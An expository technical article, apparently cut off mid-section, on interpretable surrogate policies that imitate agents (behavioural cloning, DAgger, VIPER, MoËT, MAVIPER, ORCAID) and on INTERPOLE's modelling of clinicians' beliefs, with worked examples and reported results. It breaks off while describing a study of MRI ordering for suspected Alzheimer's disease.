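# Explaining an agent by imitating it: interpretable surrogate policies and whether they track its decisions

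## What does it mean to explain an agent by imitating it?

Explanation by imitation is a family of methods for describing how an agent, or decision-maker, chooses what to do. A researcher records the situations the agent met and the choice it made in each, trains a simple model to make the same choices, and then reads that model. The agent may be a neural network that plays a video game, a system built on a language model, or a doctor who orders tests. The simple model, called a surrogate, may be a handful of if–then rules, a weighted sum or a short program. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, the attraction is that a user can reason directly with the surrogate without querying the agent. A person can read a surrogate made of ten rules in a minute, even if the agent is a neural network with millions of numbers that mean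 nothing individually.

The idea predates today's neural networks. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to capture the skill of crane operators and pilots, who did their jobs well but could not fully describe how. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) describes two students who learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart and then tried to write their skill down as a computer program. After about a week, none of their programs could complete the task. One of the students later fed recordings of his play to a learning program, which produced several controllers that worked.

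### States, actions and returns

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses a toy version of the video game Pong as a test case, which is small enough to illustrate the basic terms. A ball bounces around a screen, the player moves a paddle along the bottom edge, and the game ends when the paddle misses the ball.

The state describes the game at one moment. Here it consists of five numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its velocity in each direction, and the position of the paddle. The three actions are left, right and stay. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. When a policy plays the game, it produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The reward is a number that the player receives after each step, and the return is the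 total reward over the episode. If the reward is one point for every step that the ball stays in play, a policy that loses the ball after 40 steps has a return of 40. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect a high return.

The state distribution of a policy is how often each state occurs when that policy is in control, and it matters a good deal for imitation. For example, a skilled player almost never meets a state in which the ball is about to land and the paddle is at the far side of the screen, while a poor player often does.

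### Cloning as prediction

The simplest way to imitate an agent is behavioural cloning, a term Bratko credits to the AI researcher Donald Michie. It treats the agent's trajectories as an unordered table of examples, each pairing a state with the action the agent took. Fitting a model to this table is ordinary supervised learning, like training a program to label photographs. In the basic form described in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the learner searches a class of candidate policies, such as all trees of a certain size, for the one that disagrees with the agent on the fewest recorded examples. The method does not use rewards, so it requires no information about what the agent was trying to achieve.

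*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an early application. Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times along a fixed flight plan, producing about 90,000 logged control events. The researchers split every flight into seven stages and, for each stage, trained one decision tree for each of four controls: elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps. They kept each pilot's data separate because people fly the same plan in different ways. One pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another by repeatedly adjusting the elevators, so a model that averaged the two would not describe either pilot.

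A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests. Each test compares one feature of the state with a threshold, and the result determines which branch to follow. The path ends at a leaf, which gives the action. The tree for one pilot's use of the elevator at take-off has two tests. If the elevation (the angle of the nose above the horizon) is more than 4, the stick stays level. If it is 4 or less, the tree tests the airspeed. The stick stays level if the airspeed is zero and is pulled back sharply if it is above zero.

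To explain a single action, a reader follows its path through the tree and lists the tests along it. When the elevation is 2 and the aircraft is moving, the tree pulls the stick back because the aircraft has started to roll and its nose has not yet come up. The same path shows what would have changed the action. If the elevation had been 5, the stick would have stayed level.

Imitating an agent explains it only if the features mean something to the reader. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained trees to imitate neural networks that play Ms. Pac-Man, using 16 features that another network had compressed from the screen. In one example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is below 1.97 and feature 11 is below 20.08. A reader can check these comparisons but can't tell from them whether Ms. Pac-Man is chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost. For a simulated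 lunar lander, the same kind of model can be understood as a description of how to fly, because the features are quantities such as velocity and angle.

### Why small errors grow

Suppose a clone of a good paddle player picks the wrong action in one of every thousand states that the player visits. It looks nearly perfect on recorded games. But when the clone itself plays, it will sooner or later move left when it should have stayed still, leaving the paddle farther from the falling ball than in any recorded game. The training data have no example of what to do there, so the clone may well pick another wrong action and end up in a state even less like those it was trained on.

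*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a clone with error probability ε on the agent's own states can make as many as T²ε expected mistakes over T steps. The bound grows with the square of T because at each step the clone has a chance ε of entering unfamiliar states, where it may err at every remaining step. With ε at 0.001 and a game of 100 steps, that is up to 10 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to more errors.

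More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues cloned a human driver in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. The clone kept falling off however much data they added, because the driver's laps were all much alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. They also cloned a planning program that played a Super Mario game and always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The clone often ended up pressed against an obstacle, a position that never appeared in the program's recordings.

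Their remedy is an algorithm named DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary cloning. Then the imitator plays, the algorithm records the states the imitator reaches, and the agent labels each state with the action it would have taken there. The imitator trains again on these and all earlier examples, and the cycle repeats. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

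The guarantee changes accordingly. If the imitator errs at rate ε on the states that it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the agent takes over immediately afterwards. In the paddle game a wrong move costs little while the ball is near the top of the screen. When the ball is just above the bottom, the same move can forfeit every remaining point, so u can be as large as T and the guarantee is then no better than before. (VIPER, the tree-extraction method of Bastani and colleagues, adds extra weight to states where more is at stake.)

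Later theory has weakened the case against plain cloning. Foster and colleagues proved that, for an agent that always takes the same action in the same state, cloning with a different training loss can reduce the growth of error with task length from quadratic to linear, without further queries to the agent. But their main analysis assumes that the class of candidate policies contains the agent's own policy. A surrogate small enough to read will usually violate this assumption, because no ten-leaf tree reproduces a large neural network everywhere. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, in which some error is unavoidable whatever the algorithm or amount of computation, and the imitator has to act in the environment to find out which of its mistakes do serious harm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are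 Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as the force on a motor, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physically stable system.

The practical evidence favours DAgger for small models. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced roughly 40,000 compact imitators of neural networks and found cloning clearly weaker than DAgger on simple control problems and simulated robots. However, they measured the reward the imitators collected, and a surrogate used only for explanation never has to act in the environment. A surrogate that would play badly can still be good enough to explain why the agent acted as it did in its own recorded games. Compounding error becomes a problem for explanation when the reader uses the surrogate to predict a whole sequence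 of events, or to predict what the agent would do in states it rarely visits. DAgger helps with the second use because it records what the agent would do in unusual states, but it may also use some of a small tree's few branches on states the agent never reaches.

### Copying, performing and understanding

The same table of an agent's states and actions can be used to replicate its actions, match its performance or understand its behaviour, a distinction drawn in *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023). Methods that aim to match performance often infer a reward that the agent seems to pursue and then train a policy to collect it. The resulting policy may perform well but explain little about any particular action.

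Success at one aim is weak evidence of success at another. For example, one controller trained on recordings of Bratko's student balanced the pole and brought the cart to the centre, as the student had. But the student typically kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps before switching, while the controller switched almost as often as the simulator allowed, about five times his rate. Bratko judged that the controller gave little insight into the student's skill. He got further by replacing exact measurements with cruder facts that a person can see, such as which way the pole leans and whether it is falling or rising, and by including the direction of the previous push. The resulting tree contained a rule that sounds like one a person might follow: while pushing left with the pole rotating left, keep pushing left.

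Qian and colleagues report an even sharper divergence on the lunar lander. When trained to imitate the same neural network, a decision tree chose the network's action in 78.0% of states and a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into probabilities) did so in 73.0%. But the tree earned 45.6% of the network's return, while the regression earned 198.4%. They conclude that return should be the primary measure. That is reasonable if the goal is to land the craft, but it seems the wrong priority for explaining the network, because a surrogate that earns nearly twice the network's return must be flying differently.

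In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) trained trees on the behaviour of simulated vehicles and gave them two separate tests. They measured how often each tree predicted the right acceleration, then put the trees in control and counted collisions and traffic jams. Medium-sized trees appeared to fail less often than the largest ones, possibly because a smaller tree changes speed less often.

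### Replacing an agent or explaining it

A readable policy can therefore have two different uses. In the first, someone trains it with a neural network's help and then uses it in the network's place. Bastani and colleagues wanted policies of this kind whose safety a computer could prove. Their checker found a starting position from which their tree would lose a toy paddle game. After making the paddle slightly longer, they obtained a tree that provably never loses. These results don't show whether the original network had the same weakness, but that doesn't matter once the tree has replaced it.

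In the second job, the network stays in control and the tree explains it, so any difference between the two could mislead a reader about the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example, although its tree was meant to replace the network. The network balances a pole with finely graded forces, while the tree has only a limited set of force levels, one per leaf, and jumps rapidly between them. These jumps could wear the motor if an engineer installed the tree, and a reader who took the tree as an account of the network would wrongly conclude that the network also applies force abruptly.

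How closely researchers can check for such differences depends on their access to the agent. If they have a trained network, they can present it with any state as often as they need, and DAgger relies on this. To study a doctor, they may have only old patient records. Hüyük and colleagues, whose method INTERPOLE models a clinician's changing beliefs alongside the choices, point out that researchers in medicine usually cannot experiment on live cases and cannot observe the patient's true condition. Records also omit much of what the person was thinking. The pilots in the flight simulator reacted to events at least a second late, and the log did not show which event had prompted an action, so the researchers had to pair each action with the state at an estimated earlier moment. Some people can be queried too, as the human kart driver was for DAgger, and an outsider may know a company's network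 only through its logs.

### From actions to reasons

Four terms describe how well a surrogate explains an agent. Fidelity, also called action agreement, is the share of tested states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the agent. Faithfulness is whether the reasons an explanation gives are the ones that drive the agent's choice. Coverage is the set or share of situations an explanation applies to. Simulatability is how easily a person can work out a policy's action by hand from its description. The main alternative to surrogates for explaining neural networks is the saliency map, a picture of how strongly each part of an input affects the agent's output.

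Fidelity is the easiest of these to compute, but high fidelity does not by itself establish faithfulness. For example, a surrogate for an agent that plays a paddle game might consist of one rule: move toward the side where the ball is. The agent may follow that rule, or it may calculate where the ball will land and go there. The two rules give the same action in most states of most games, so the surrogate would score well even if it were wrong about why the agent moves the paddle.

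## How is a neural network's policy turned into a decision tree?

VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, is a widely used method for turning a network's policy into a decision tree. It builds on DAgger, which records only the action the agent would take in each state the imitator reaches. Many reinforcement learning methods also estimate how much reward would follow from each available action, and VIPER uses these estimates to decide in which states the tree's accuracy matters most.

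### The extraction loop

VIPER needs a trained network, a game or simulator to play in, and an empty table of examples. It then repeats five steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. Play several episodes with the latest tree and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network plays.
2. Ask the network which action it would take in each recorded state.
3. Add these pairs of states and actions to the table, which keeps everything from earlier rounds.
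4. Draw a training set from the table, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a new tree to that training set.

VIPER grows a new tree from a different sample in every round, so the last tree may not be the best. At the end, it compares the trees from all rounds and keeps the best one. For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 episodes each and chose among the 80 resulting trees.

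The fifth step uses CART, a standard algorithm for growing trees. CART starts with all the examples in one group. It tries thresholds on every feature and keeps the split that makes the two new groups most uniform. A common measure of uniformity is the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each action. A group that is half "left" and half "right" has an index of 0.5, and a group that is all "left" has an index of 0. CART then splits each new group in the same way until the groups are uniform or the tree reaches a size limit. It never revises an earlier split, which makes it fast, but a first split that looks good on its own can lead to a larger tree than the task requires.

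### Weighting states by what is at stake

The weights in the fourth step are what distinguish VIPER from DAgger. Let Q\*(s,a) be the total future reward if the player takes action a in state s and the network makes every decision after that. Let V\*(s) be the same quantity when the network also chooses the first action. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V\*(s) − minₐ Q\*(s,a),

which is the amount a player would lose by taking the worst available action once.

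In one state of a paddle game, the ball is near the top of the screen and the two available actions are worth 10 and 9.8 points, so the weight is 0.2. In another, the ball is about to land and the actions are worth 10 and 0, so the weight is 10. VIPER draws the second state 50 times as often. CART counts examples, so it will use its splits on states like the second one. Resampling has the same effect on average as changing the error measure inside CART, and it leaves the standard algorithm unchanged.

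The weight is fairly crude because it depends on the worst action, not the action the tree takes. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, the weight is 10, and CART treats both possible mistakes as equally bad even though one loses a hundred times as much value as the other. The exact loss is V\*(s) minus the value of the tree's choice. Bastani and colleagues start with this loss and then replace it with the cruder upper bound, which is easier to optimise.

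Some networks have no action values. Policy-gradient methods, for example, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. For these networks, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. If a network gives two actions probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the weight is about 4.6, and if it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the weight is about 0.4. This measures how strongly the network favours one action, which may differ from how much reward is at stake, because a network can be almost certain about a choice that hardly affects the reward. Kohler and colleagues did not make this substitution and treated networks trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, as incompatible with the weighting.

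### A guarantee that does not cover trees

Bastani and colleagues first define a general algorithm, Q-DAgger, which applies the weighting to any kind of imitator, and then adapt it to trees. Their theory is for Q-DAgger and relies on the fact that the difference in return between the network and the imitator equals the sum of the exact losses from the imitator's choices along the way. If those losses are small in the states the imitator visits, its return must be close to the network's.

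From this they prove that, with high probability and after enough rounds, one of the imitators loses at most

Tε + a term that stays roughly constant as T grows,

where T is the number of steps and ε is the lowest average weighted error that any policy in the chosen class can achieve on the states collected. By comparison, DAgger's bound of uTε counts all errors equally and charges each one at u, the cost of the worst.

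The difference can be large. Suppose a game lasts 100 steps and the worst possible mistake loses 100 points. An imitator errs in 1% of the states it visits, but only in states where no action loses more than one point. Ignoring the constant term, DAgger's bound allows a loss of 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100 points. Q-DAgger's bound allows a loss of only 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1 point, because it depends on how many points a mistake can lose in the states where the imitator errs.

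One reason not to rely on this result when reading a tree is that the number of rounds it requires grows with the square of T and the square of the largest weight. In the example above, that is on the order of 100 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, while Bastani and colleagues ran 80 on Pong.

More basically, the proof does not apply to trees at all. Like DAgger's proof, it holds only for a learner whose average error over all the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Algorithms with this property exist when the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which roughly means that small improvements always lead toward the best solution. A weighted sum of features can meet this condition, but a tree can't because its structure changes in jumps. For example, replacing the feature at the top of the tree changes every branch below it. VIPER therefore retrains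 CART on all the data in each round as a heuristic, with no proof that the result is close to the best tree.

Another option is to check the finished surrogate rather than seek guarantees for the training algorithm. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, did this for a network's policy rewritten as an ordered list of rules in the programming language Prolog. The test was a key-and-door puzzle with 16,944 reachable states, few enough to record the network's action in every one and then calculate an upper limit on the return lost where the rules and the network disagree. This limit was informative in all 15 runs and typically about 13,700 times tighter than the general worst-case formula. The surrogate only has to give one action per state, so the calculation should work for trees too. But it requires a complete list of states and a model of the environment, which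 rules out most tasks that people need a network for.

### What VIPER's trees achieved

The 2018 results are best on Pong. The deep Q-network played from screen images and achieved the perfect score of 21, while the tree received a short list of numbers describing the ball and the paddle. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that could reach a given score with each method.

| Score on Pong | VIPER | DAgger |
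|---|---|---|
| 0 (level with the opponent) | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

A node is either a test or a leaf. Both methods use the same network and tree-growing algorithm, so the weighting probably explains the difference.

On cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, a tree with 3 nodes was enough for the perfect score of 200. That tree is a single test with two outcomes, which shows how easy the benchmark is. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree earned a return of 4,014, close to the network's 4,189, but its 9,757 nodes are too many for anyone to read in practice.

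Having a network to imitate helped. On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues also tried an older method that trains a tree policy without a finished network to imitate, and it had reached a reward of only 104.3 after 200,000 practice episodes. More recent work, such as *SPOT* (2025), again optimises a tree directly for reward. This may produce better controllers, but the resulting tree does not explain any network because it was not trained to imitate one.

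Later experiments suggest that the early results somewhat overstated how well trees match their networks. *DiPRL* (2026) reports that VIPER still matches its network on cart-pole, but scores 164 to the network's 283 on a lunar-landing task and 0.55 to its 0.97 on the DoorKey puzzle. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves performed about as well as their networks on most tasks but much worse on half-cheetah and a walking robot. Kohler and colleagues compared several methods on Atari games, using object positions as inputs, and found that Q-DAgger was the best, although the average surrogate still did not match its network.

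All of these figures measure how well the surrogate plays, which suits VIPER's original purpose of verification. Bastani and colleagues checked, for example, how far the inputs can shift before the action changes. This took under three seconds per state for the Pong tree. A specialised tool checking a neural network on the same task took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

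The weighting helps the tree earn reward, but it can hide some of the network's behaviour from a reader. A state with a weight near zero almost disappears from the training set, so the tree's action there is close to arbitrary. For example, a network might always drift the paddle back to the centre while the ball is far away. If this habit doesn't affect reward, VIPER gives little weight to reproducing it, and someone reading the tree would not learn that it exists. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) reports that its best VIPER tree for cart-pole earned a perfect reward while choosing the network's action in about 97% of states. Bastani and colleagues constructed a small task in which the policy that more often agrees with the network earns much less reward.

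On the other hand, a tree small enough to read cannot match the network everywhere, and readers often most want explanations of the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. A tree that matches the network at the moments when a game is won or lost could be more useful than one that agrees with it slightly more often overall. But readers need to know which kind of tree they have, and they cannot tell from a perfect score.

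### Boundaries at an angle

The size of VIPER's trees depends partly on the shape of the network's decision boundaries. Each test uses a single feature, so a tree can only divide the state space along lines parallel to its axes. If the network's behaviour changes along a diagonal, the tree has to approximate it with a staircase, which takes more tests.

Vasic and colleagues illustrate this with a square grid that has exits on the left and right. The best policy is to go left from any cell below the diagonal and right from any cell above it. To express this policy, VIPER needs a tree with 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 nodes on a 10 × 10 grid, even though the rule is no more complicated on the larger grid.

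The problem gets much worse with more features. Garrido-Merchán proves that if each feature is divided into B steps, a list of single-feature rules may need on the order of B^(d−1) rules to follow one slanted boundary across d features. With ten steps per feature, that is roughly 10 rules for two features and 10,000 for five.

*MoËT* (short for "mixture of expert trees") adds a gating function that divides the states among a few small trees, called experts. The gate compares weighted sums of the features, so the boundaries it draws between groups of states can lie at any angle. Training alternates between the trees and the gate. Each tree trains on all the examples, giving more weight to those for which it is currently responsible, and then the gate adjusts to send each example to the trees that predict it well. Everything else follows VIPER, including the rounds of play and the weighting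 of states. In one version, the gate selects a single tree for each state, so a reader can trace a decision through one comparison of sums and one path through that tree.

Whatever the size of the grid, this model needs only one line and two experts that each always give the same action. On cart-pole, it again reduces to two constant experts. The whole policy is to push right if 2.18 × cart position + 7.22 × cart velocity + 20.64 × pole angle + 25.33 × the pole's angular velocity is greater than −1, and left otherwise. This rule matches the network in over 99% of states. The best VIPER tree for the same network was six levels deep and less faithful to its choices.

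The rule may not be easier to understand. A person can read a threshold on the pole's angle at a glance but needs a calculator for a sum of four quantities in different units, and the size of a coefficient does not directly show how much the feature matters. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, judged that the improvement over VIPER was too small to justify the more complicated policy. Whether the extra complexity is justified probably depends on the task. Where the network responds to a combination of features, as it seems to on cart-pole, a series of simple tests is the more misleading description, because it suggests thresholds that the network does not have.

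### Several agents at once

Milani and colleagues studied teams of agents. In one of their test environments, two defenders protect two targets from an adversary. Only one target is real, and the adversary doesn't know which. The defenders succeed if they split up and cover both.

The simplest approach, called IVIPER, extracts a tree from each network separately. It trains one agent's tree while the other agents continue to use their networks. This works well for a single agent, but it can fail when all the trees play together, because each tree learned to cooperate with networks, which are more capable than the trees it now plays with.

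MAVIPER grows the team's trees together, one level at a time. Before adding a level to a tree, it predicts what every tree in the team would do once finished and removes examples in which too few would choose correctly, on the reasoning that one agent's good move achieves little if its teammates get theirs wrong. IVIPER weights a state by how much an agent could lose if its teammates act as their networks would, while MAVIPER averages this loss over the actions that the others might take.

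With trees at most six levels deep, replacing one network with its MAVIPER tree kept at least 75% of the team's original performance in all three test environments. The advantage of growing the trees jointly appeared when a whole team switched to trees. Against a range of adversaries, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded 44 percentage points more often than IVIPER's. The two MAVIPER defenders each relied mostly on the position of a different target. Both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real target, which leaves the other uncovered and may reveal which one is real.

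The MAVIPER paper states that the trees are meant to be deployed in place of the networks. Its changes make sense for that purpose but are harder to justify as a way of explaining the networks. MAVIPER discards examples because the other trees would fail on them, which has nothing to do with how the original network decides. The division of labour between its defenders could be a faithful copy of the networks' strategy or a solution that suits small trees. IVIPER seems the safer choice for explaining one network in a team, because it leaves the other networks in place.

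### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

VIPER and related methods query the network in every round and need an environment in which to run the tree. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) uses only a set of the agent's trajectories, recorded once, along with the estimated value of every action in each state. Its surrogate is a linear model that turns weighted sums of the features into action probabilities.

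Plain cloning can also learn from fixed recordings, but it treats all disagreements alike. Dispoto and colleagues start from a mathematical bound on how much worse the surrogate can perform than the agent:

surrogate's return − agent's return ≥ A − C·D².

A is the surrogate's average advantage, which measures how much better or worse its actions are than the agent's in the states the agent visits. It is usually negative when the agent is good. D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. C is a constant that depends on how heavily the task discounts future rewards. Training raises A and lowers a measure of the distance between the policies, so the surrogate learns to imitate the agent and, above all, to avoid the mistakes that lose the most reward.

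Unlike VIPER's weight, the advantage depends on which wrong action the surrogate takes. In the earlier example with actions worth 10, 9.9 and 0, the penalty is 0.1 for choosing the second and 10 for choosing the third.

The bound is more useful for guiding training than as a guarantee. At a typical discount factor of 0.99, C is about 495,000, so even a small difference between the policies makes the bound useless as a prediction. Dispoto and colleagues replace C with an adjustable setting, which they set to 0.01 for one of their tasks.

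That task was to balance a pendulum using 100 numbered actions, many of which apply nearly the same force. The combined method achieved a higher average return than cloning and varied less between runs. The authors designed the task so that several actions would be equally good, which is when information about advantage should help most. On mountain car, in which a car rocks back and forth to escape a valley, small errors do little damage and cloning alone was sufficient. The extra term therefore seems to help when mistakes compound or when many actions are interchangeable, and to add little otherwise.

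Their most interesting example is a trading agent that was a large ensemble of trees, not a neural network. It received prices, trading volumes and the time, and chose whether to buy or sell short. The linear surrogate amounted to one rule: buy if the volume of offers to buy at the best price exceeds the volume of offers to sell, and sell short if it is smaller. The surrogate's profits were satisfactory compared with the agent's, and the rule makes sense because strong demand tends to push the price up.

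It's less clear how well the rule describes the agent. A standard measure of feature importance showed that the agent made substantial use of most of its inputs, while the rule uses only two. Dispoto and colleagues believe the surrogate found the core of the strategy under a lot of noise, but it may instead have found only the part that a linear model can express. Profit can't distinguish these possibilities, because the rule would make the same money whether or not the agent follows it.

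### Continuous actions

A network that controls a robot usually outputs a quantity, such as the force on a joint, instead of choosing from a list of actions. An ordinary tree has one fixed value per leaf, so it can only approximate a smooth response in steps. The pole-balancing tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* had this problem, even though its forces stayed close to the network's in recorded states.

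The remedy is to put a formula in each leaf. Bastani and colleagues had already done this in one experiment, where a 3-node tree with linear leaves imitated a classical control algorithm on cart-pole. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a general method that combines linear leaves with slanted (oblique) splits.

ORCAID first runs the network and clusters the states it visits, so that very common situations, such as the start of an episode, don't dominate the data. It then creates new states by adding a little noise to the cluster centres and records the network's action in each. To split a group of states, the algorithm tries many random slanted cuts, fits a linear formula to the network's actions on each side, and picks the cut with the smallest error. It removes features that contribute little and merges neighbouring regions if one formula can serve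 both. Finally, a version of DAgger adds states where the surrogate's action is far from the network's.

For mountain car, the result is two rules. The acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4 in one region of the state space and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other, where x is the car's position and v is its velocity. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that these rules perform as well as the network.

The method does not use action values, so it gives no extra weight to decisions where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, and it works with networks that VIPER's weighting cannot handle. It also needs a different measure of fidelity, because two continuous actions are almost never exactly equal. The measure used is the average squared difference between the network's actions and the tree's.

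The main result comes from nine control tasks, in which ORCAID usually preserved far more of the network's return than ordinary trees did, with smaller models. On half-cheetah, it kept 78% of the return with a model size of 3,215, counting the conditions and coefficients, while the ordinary trees kept 47% at a size of 6,032. On a double pendulum, where tiny errors bring the poles down, ORCAID matched the network and the ordinary trees kept only 5%. (The half-cheetah tree of Bastani and colleagues kept 96%, but it imitated a different network and trained on different data, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

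Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tested Cubist, an older program that learns rules with linear formulas but splits on one feature at a time. Its actions were closer to the network's than ORCAID's were on seven of the nine tasks, and it kept 85% of the return on half-cheetah. Its models were larger than ORCAID's on every task, and more than twice as large on half-cheetah. Most of the gain over ordinary trees may therefore come from the linear leaves, while the slanted splits may mainly keep the model small. An additional test on a simple pendulum also suggests that the linear formulas matter. When the researchers replaced them with constants, the return of a two-level ORCAID model fell from 88% of the network's to 65%.

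Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to study the networks. One network controlled a simulated swimmer with two joints, and ORCAID divided its behaviour into two regions that resemble a power stroke and a recovery stroke. The swimmer's body is symmetric, so a rule that works when it bends one way should also work when it bends the other. The researchers mirrored a rule's condition and made the network follow the rule in the mirrored region. The return went up in some runs, which suggests that the network had learned the stroke better on one side than on the other.

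## How can a human's decisions be explained from records alone?

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues could test their account of the swimming network by changing the network's behaviour and measuring the return. Researchers who want to explain a doctor's decisions usually have only records of what the doctor ordered and what the tests found. With only records, they can't run such experiments or use DAgger or VIPER, which need an agent that answers queries.

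Medicine also has two complications that a paddle game lacks. The doctor can't observe the patient's condition directly. A test result only makes a disease more or less likely, so a decision may depend on every result so far, and two patients with the same result today may need different treatment. The doctor may also be mistaken about what a result means. For example, a doctor who overestimates a test's accuracy may stop testing too early, which will look careless to anyone who assumes the doctor knew the true error rate.

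### From test results to beliefs to actions

Hüyük and colleagues designed INTERPOLE for this situation. It represents a doctor's belief as a list of probabilities, one for each condition the patient might have. Test results change the belief, and the belief determines how likely the doctor is to take each action.

If the doctor takes action aₜ at visit t and sees result zₜ, the new belief is

bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ Σₛ bₜ(s) · T(s′ | s, aₜ) · O(zₜ | aₜ, s′).

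Here bₜ(s) is the probability the doctor gave to condition s before seeing the result. T is the probability that the patient moves from condition s to condition s′, and O is the probability of seeing this result in a patient with condition s′. The symbol ∝ means the values still need rescaling to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence, but T and O are the doctor's own assumptions and may be wrong.

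Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a patient is healthy and orders a test. The doctor assumes that healthy patients test negative 90% of the time, that sick patients test negative 20% of the time, and that the patient's condition does not change in the meantime. If the test is negative, the value for "healthy" is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and for "sick" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Dividing 0.45 by the sum of the two values, 0.55, gives a belief of about 0.82 that the patient is healthy. A second negative test would raise it to about 0.95. A doctor who thought that sick patients test negative 40% of the time would have reached only about 0.69 after the first test.

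The belief then determines the probability of each action:

π(a | b) = exp(−η‖b − μₐ‖²) / Σₐ′ exp(−η‖b − μₐ′‖²).

Each action a has a mean vector μₐ, a point in the space of beliefs. The closer the current belief is to an action's mean vector, the more likely the doctor is to take that action. The number η controls how consistent the doctor is. If η is 0, the doctor chooses at random, and if η is very large, the doctor almost always takes the action whose mean vector is closest.

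In the example, suppose the mean vector for sending the patient home is complete certainty of health, and the one for testing again is an even split between healthy and sick. With η at 10, the probability of sending the patient home is under 1% before any test, about 80% after one negative result and about 98% after two. The two actions are equally likely when the belief in health is 0.75. This point is called a decision boundary. It shows how sure the doctor has to be before sending the patient home, which is the main thing a reader learns from the model.

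### Fitting the model to records

The records contain actions and test results but never the patient's true condition or the doctor's beliefs. INTERPOLE therefore uses a variant of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden quantities. It starts with a guess at all the unknown numbers: T, O, the belief before the first visit, η and the mean vectors. It then repeats two steps:

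1. Use the current guess to calculate how likely each patient was to be in each condition at each visit, given everything in that patient's record.
2. Adjust the numbers slightly so that the recorded results and actions become more probable on average over those possible conditions.

The process stops when no further adjustment helps. Hüyük and colleagues call their algorithm "EM-like" because, in every second step, INTERPOLE only looks for better numbers, whereas ordinary EM finds the best possible ones. INTERPOLE also uses a prior, a judgement made in advance about which values are plausible.

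INTERPOLE fits T and O to the test results and the doctor's actions together, whereas a conventional disease model would fit them to the test results alone. If doctors act as though a test were more reliable than it is, the estimate of O can therefore move toward their view. But the estimate must also fit patients' actual results, which pulls it back toward the true error rate. The fitted "beliefs" are thus something of a compromise between the doctor's assumptions and the facts.

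Hüyük and colleagues checked the method on a simulated doctor whose beliefs they knew. In this environment, called DIAG, a patient either has a disease or doesn't, each test is wrong 40% of the time, and the doctor keeps testing until confident enough to give a diagnosis. INTERPOLE was only slightly better than its rivals at predicting when the doctor would stop. Its error was 5.38, compared with 5.42 for the best alternative and 5.91 for a recurrent neural network, which is a network that reads a sequence one step at a time. But its estimates of the doctor's beliefs were about 40 times closer to the truth than those of the best alternative. (It also did best when the simulated doctor misjudged the test's accuracy.)

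Models that predict a doctor's actions about equally well can therefore give very different accounts of what the doctor was thinking. However, the test favoured INTERPOLE because the simulated doctor formed beliefs and chose actions the way INTERPOLE assumes, and the researchers gave the algorithm some of the true values, including those for how the patient's condition changes. The result shows that INTERPOLE can recover a doctor's beliefs if the doctor reasons this way, but it doesn't show that real doctors reason this way.

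### MRI scans for suspected Alzheimer's disease

The main study with real data used records of 1,737 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), who had visits every six months. After the researchers removed visits with missing scores or long gaps, 1,626 patients remained, typically with three consecutive visits each. The decision was whether to order a brain MRI.

The model allows for three conditions: normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. For each visit, it receives a rating of the patient's dementia symptoms, in three bands, and the MRI result if there was a scan. The MRI result records whether the volume of the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory) was above average, average or below average.

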